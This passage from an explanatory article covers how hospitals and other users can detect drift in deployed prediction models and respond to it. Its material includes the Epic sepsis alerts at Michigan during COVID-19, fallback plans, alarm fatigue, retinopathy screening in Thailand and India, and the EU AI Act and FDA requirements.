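| Week relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
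| Second week | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Third week | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Fourth week | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Sixth week | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert began to rise in the second week, when the number of alerts still looked normal. A threshold on the share could therefore have triggered a warning a week earlier than a threshold on the number. Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived.

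Wong and colleagues say that cancelled elective operations and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share, but the cancellations alone can't. Even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the cancellations would have raised the share only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients), not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual or whom the model misclassified. The study did not check whether the alerts were correct, so its counts can't distinguish between the two.

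The model was also weak before the pandemic. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, it had an AUROC of 0.63 in nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. A patient with an alert had only a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay, so most alerts were already false, though drift may have made them intolerable.

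A later comparison of nine hospitals supports the idea that the mix of patients matters. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. If so, the model becomes less accurate overall when a hospital admits more of these patients, even if its accuracy for each kind of patient stays the same.

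To separate the explanations, the hospitals could have reviewed random samples of patients with and without COVID-19 and compared the model's accuracy in each group with its accuracy in 2019. Rotalinti and colleagues similarly recommend checking first whether performance has fallen, then looking for changes in the population or in measurements, and finally reviewing how staff assign diagnoses. They caution that nobody yet has a good way to work out how much each cause contributes. Standardisation can divide a fall between changes in patient mix and changes in performance within groups, but only for the groups that the hospital has recorded.

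### Attributes that the monitor may not have

A hospital can't chart the model's sensitivity for an ethnic group if it doesn't know which patients belong to it. UK data protection law treats data on health and ethnic origin, but not age or sex, as special category data with extra protection. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that the same law requires fair processing, and that drift which disadvantages a group protected by the Equality Act can be a legal problem even when it raises little clinical concern. A hospital that collects no sensitive attributes therefore reduces the legal risk of handling them but can't detect drift that unlawfully disadvantages a protected group.

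Some organisations guess the attribute from a proxy such as a postcode, which weakens the alarm. Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 80% in one group and is still 90% elsewhere, but only 70% of the patients the proxy assigns to that group belong to it. The sensitivity measured for the assigned patients is then 83%, so the fall looks like seven points instead of ten. Detecting it takes about 134 true cases instead of 69.

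Privacy rules can also hide the counts. Subasri and colleagues had to suppress any number of 10 or less in their published tables. In a group with 12 sepsis cases a month, the model would normally miss one or two, or two or three if its sensitivity fell to 80%. A monthly report under the same rule would show neither figure. The hospital's staff can run the chart on the full records and share only whether it has crossed its limit.

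The categories used to group patients can also change. Rotalinti and colleagues mention medical records that add non-binary and intersex categories. Some patients then move out of the older categories, so the baselines for those groups no longer describe quite the same people. Staff would have to recalculate the baselines from patients recorded under the new definitions, and collecting enough cases for a small group might take years.

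## What should happen when an alarm sounds?

An alarm reduces harm only if a person or a rule then changes how the next cases are handled. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, object that most monitoring stops at the alarm and leaves open whether to recalibrate the model, collect labels, retrain it or return to an earlier version. Staff should decide this before the first alarm, because it is hard to decide well when the waiting room is crowded.

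### From a log entry to a full stop

In the invented emergency department, the possible responses might look like this:

| Response | What happens |
|---|---|
| Record | The software stores the drift statistic and the time, and interrupts nobody |
| Warn a named person | The engineer on duty gets a message and has to answer it the same day |
| Narrow the model's authority | Nurses use the printed chart for the group that has drifted, and the model scores everyone else |
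| Fall back to rules | Nurses use the chart for all patients |
| Switch to a backup model | A second model, checked on recent patients, produces the scores |
| Stop | The department sends ambulances elsewhere until it can assess patients safely |

The warning goes to a named engineer because a message to a shared mailbox may go unread. If the engineer doesn't answer in time, the next response should start automatically. The order in the table is not fixed. A backup model disrupts the nurses' work less than the chart does, but staff need more evidence before they can trust it.

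*The Alignment Flywheel*, by Malomgré and Simoens (2026), applies a similar scale to single decisions. Their design blocks actions that a separate evaluator scores as unsafe and allows those it scores as safe. If the evaluator is too uncertain, or if people have checked too few cases of that kind, the system halts or refuses and sends the case for review. In their example, an assistant drafts a reply to a patient who asks whether to keep taking a new medicine after a side effect. Even if the draft scores as safe, it goes to a clinician if the hospital has rarely checked such advice. Malomgré and Simoens show that the design runs, but acknowledge that they can't yet provide evidence for all its intended uses.

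### Who takes over, and can they cope?

The right response depends on how much harm stopping does. A stationary rover can wait for hours, whereas an emergency department that stops assessing patients endangers them. A lender is in between, since a week without new loans costs money and inconveniences applicants but rarely injures anyone.

The right response to an alarm also depends on the capacity of whoever takes over. If a nurse needs four minutes per patient to use the printed chart, using it for all 200 daily patients takes more than 13 hours of nursing time. If the alarm concerns only patients over 80, who make up 15% of arrivals, using it for them alone takes two hours. A department that can spare only one nurse should therefore narrow the model's authority, unless it has reason to think the other patients are in danger too.

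A backup model trained on the same past data as the main model may not help at all when the patient population changes, because the two will tend to fail on the same patients. An earlier version of the main model is a good backup when a faulty update caused the problem, but a poor one when the patients have changed. In simulations by Lamaakal and colleagues, going back to an earlier version reduced the error rate by 4 to 6 percentage points, depending on the kind of drift, while retraining reduced it by 8.5 to 10.5 points.

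Written rules can fail at the same time as the model, for example when both rely on readings from a faulty oximeter. Before choosing a fallback, staff need to know which inputs have drifted and whether the fallback uses them.

### A controller that chooses the response

Lamaakal and colleagues built a controller, Drift2Act, that chooses among such responses automatically:

1. Monitors that need no labels compare recent cases with the reference data. From their results, the controller estimates the probability of no drift, covariate drift, concept drift, or drift in one subgroup.
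2. The controller requests the correct answers for a random sample of n cases from a window of 1,024, and calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate in that window.
3. If the bound is at or below a limit, here 20%, the model continues. The controller can still choose a cheap correction, weighing its expected benefit against its cost.
4. If the bound is above the limit, the system hands cases to a fallback, such as human review. It then schedules a return to an earlier version or, if that isn't possible, retraining.

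The bound, which they call a certificate, is

U = error rate in the sample + √( ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n )

where δ is the accepted probability of error. They set it at 5% for the whole run and divide it between the checks, so that the bound should hold at every check with a probability of at least 95%. This design separates evidence of drift, which leads the controller to request more labels, from evidence of harm, which triggers the fallback.

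The comparison used data streams whose labels arrived 50 steps late. One stream consisted of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. The costs, in arbitrary units, were 0.3 for handing over cases, 1.5 for returning to an earlier version and 12 for retraining.

| Policy | Total cost | Steps above the 20% limit | Steps to recover | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms alone | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 5% |
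| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 82% |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 21% |
| Refusing cases with low confidence | 9.8 | 14 | 160 | 14% |
| Controller without the certificate | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 16% |
| Controller with the certificate | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 10% |

Constant adaptation, which adjusts the model to every new batch of unlabelled data, recovered quickly but kept intervening when nothing was wrong. Alarms alone added little overhead but left the model performing poorly for longest. The ranking was much the same on two other streams of images and one of product reviews. Late labels kept the controller in its fallback longer. On the tissue images, this increased recovery time from 54 steps with immediate labels to 78 with labels delayed by 100 steps.

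These figures need independent confirmation because some contradict the paper's own definitions. The paper defines recovery time as the number of steps from the start of the drift until the error rate is back at or below 20%. The error rate is above that limit at every earlier step, so a 62-step recovery implies at least 62 violations, but the table lists none.

The certificate has a similar problem. The published settings use 8, 32 or 64 labels per check. With 64 labels, the square root in the formula is at least 0.30, so the bound would be above the 20% limit even if the model got all 64 cases right. The system could then never leave its fallback. Certifying a model that made no errors would take about 180 labels at the first check and about 370 by the thousandth.

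Even a correct certificate describes the average error rate over a window, not the risk in the next case. If the error rate jumped from 5% to 40%, the average over 1,024 cases would take about 440 cases to pass 20%, and the labels would arrive 50 steps later. The guarantee also requires random sampling.

### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

The best-known account of the problems loud failure causes concerns a Google system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. They found that the image quality the model required conflicted with what the clinics could achieve.

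*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that nurses had been sending eye photographs to specialists and waiting up to ten weeks for a result. Google's system could in principle give one in ten minutes, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected picture showed a healthy eye.

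A gate should refuse a bad photograph. The weak part was the fallback of sending the patient to a specialist, because Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. The health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or 2.7 million. If a fifth of those patients had needed a specialist because of a bad photograph, each specialist would have had 2,700 extra appointments a year, or about 11 every working day.

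The researchers changed the fallback during the study. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how patients with unreadable images, instead of being referred automatically, began to have their images and records reviewed together by eye specialists. This avoided some needless journeys without lowering the standard for images.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on the screening of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. As a safety measure, regional specialists also read every image. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, and the specialists detected 84.8%. People who take over from a model are therefore not always more accurate than it is, so a plan that relies on them should also measure their errors.

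Refusals remained common as use of the system spread. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 people after the system had screened about 600,000 in India. The system classified 20.9% of the photographs as unreadable, compared with 13.1% for human graders. It refused 32.5% of patients over 60 but only 14.9% of younger ones, possibly because cloudy lenses and small pupils are more common in old age. A limit on image quality can shift most of the extra journeys onto one group.

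This caution also had benefits, as all 146 patients with severe disease in the sample got a referral. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set a strict limit on image quality to protect diagnostic accuracy, and that each institution could in principle choose its own. In 2024 Google licensed the model to partners that aim to provide 6 million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*.

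### Fewer alarms or more?

People who receive many false alarms stop responding to them. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of five intensive care units for a month. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, and 89% of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that doctors became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. The sepsis alerts that Michigan's hospital switched off in 2020 are an extreme case of the same problem.

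These studies concern alarms about individual patients. Engineers get drift alarms much less often, so the percentages may not apply to them, but the argument for fewer alarms probably does. Suppose a sensitive monitor detects 95% of harmful shifts, but staff investigate only 40% of its many alarms. They would then investigate 38% of harmful shifts. If a less sensitive monitor detects 80% and staff investigate 90% of its few alarms, they would investigate 72%.

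The case for more alarms starts from the fact that staff complain about false alarms every week, but nobody complains about a missed one until somebody traces the harm. The pressure on a threshold is therefore nearly always upwards. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes an eye-screening system in India with the opposite fault to Google's. It accepted 99.5% of the images. Human graders found 50 of the 686 eyes unreadable, and the system recognised only four of these. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, so rejecting these images would have sent some patients to a doctor they needed. The system also detected only 26.5% of cases of swelling in the central retina.

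Override rates alone can't show whether an alarm is worth keeping. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 warnings about prescriptions. Doctors overrode 77% of the warnings about allergies and 78% of those about kidney function. The researchers reviewed a sample of these decisions and judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that switched off every type of warning its doctors usually overrode would have lost the useful kidney warnings along with the allergy warnings that were mostly a nuisance.

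Setting separate thresholds for recording a shift and for warning staff eases this conflict. The department can record many small shifts and review them once a month, but it should send each person only as many warnings as that person can investigate. Staff should also review a sample of the warnings they dismissed.

Removing the cause of an alarm is often better than changing its threshold. Poor photographs are a problem in American primary care, where a retina specialist told The Hospitalist that photographers need monitoring as well as initial training. Changing the product can also change the number of refusals. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024), one system refused 84 of 865 patients because of image quality. A second system refused 21 of the remaining 781, and human graders then refused only two more.

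### Returning to service

Control engineers make the condition for switching back stricter than the condition for switching away, and the same principle applies here. When an alarm stops, that may mean only that the reference data have caught up with the drift. The department could return its model to service in these steps:

1. Find the cause, starting with sensors, software and recording practices, which are quicker to check than a change in the patients.
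2. Repair the fault, retrain the model, or decide that the drift is harmless and write down why.
3. Test the repaired system on past cases, including those that caused the alarm and those that the old version handled correctly.
4. Let the model score current patients while nurses continue to use the chart, and have a doctor review a random sample of the scores.
5. Return the model to one shift or one group of patients first, with the old arrangement ready to resume.
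6. Replace the reference data if the population has changed, recalculate the thresholds, and record who approved the return.

Step 3 matters because an update intended to improve a model can make it worse, as Brant and colleagues warn. Malomgré and Simoens treat each correction as a numbered release with its own test results. It goes to a few systems before the rest, and engineers can withdraw it.

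Step 4 usually takes longest. Suppose the department wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the model's error rate is below 12%. If the true rate is 8%, it needs about 360 reviewed cases for an 80% chance of success. At 20 reviews a day, that takes 18 days. The delay is acceptable if the chart works tolerably well, but the department has to account for it when working out whether its nurses can cope. If step 1 shows that the alarm was false, the department can skip most of this process. It should not raise the threshold after a single false alarm, since it expected a few when it chose the threshold.

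### Testing the alarm

An alarm that never sounds may be broken, and the only way to find out is to feed it a shift that should trigger it. Engineers can do this on a copy of the live data, so that no patient is affected. For example, they could replace ten patients under 40 each day with ten aged 70 or over, the five-point change that the department's daily test should detect after about 12 days on average. If the alarm takes 40 days on average over fifty such runs, something between the data and the alarm isn't working. Fifty runs without the change show whether false alarms are as rare as intended.

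Lamaakal and colleagues give a good model for a wider test. For each dataset they generated 200 artificial episodes of 1,500 steps, in which drift began at a random point between steps 300 and 600. The drift could be sudden, gradual or intermittent. To imitate another laboratory's equipment, they blurred the tissue images and altered the colours of the stain. To simulate drift in a subgroup, they changed only a minority of the images. For concept drift, they left the images alone and changed some of the correct answers. A monitor of inputs should not raise an alarm in that last test, so staff have to catch this kind of drift by reviewing cases.

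Injected shifts cover only the kinds of drift that somebody has thought of. Lamaakal and colleagues tuned their controller on episodes with injected shifts, and one of their evaluation streams contained the same broad kinds of artificial drift, which probably inflated the results on that stream. A department should keep some kinds of shift out of the tuning and use them only for testing.

The test should also cover what happens after the alarm. Once or twice a year, staff could send an alarm marked as a test at an inconvenient hour and check that the engineer on duty answers, that the model hands over control, and that the nurses can find the printed chart and know how to use it.

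### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Under Article 15, backup and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve robustness. Article 14 requires that people be able to halt the system in a safe state. Article 72 requires the provider (the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name) to have a plan for collecting and analysing performance data after release.

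These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

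In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get future changes approved in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, finalised in December 2024, recommends submitting a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. The protocol should include plans for monitoring the device in real use. A manufacturer can then retrain a drifting model without a new application, as long as the change stays within the plan. A draft guidance from January 2025 also recommends a plan for monitoring performance after release. Such guidance does not bind manufacturers, but they must follow a change plan once the FDA has authorised it.

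None of these texts sets a numerical threshold for drift or for an acceptable fall in accuracy. The AI Act makes the provider declare the system's accuracy, and the FDA expects the manufacturer to propose the criteria that a changed model must meet. The provider or manufacturer is therefore responsible for choosing a number and justifying it.

Acting on the alarm is partly the user's responsibility. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must monitor it and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act doesn't require one named person to be responsible for each threshold. A hospital that develops a high-risk system for its own use is both provider and user, so it has to choose the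 threshold as well as respond to the alarm.
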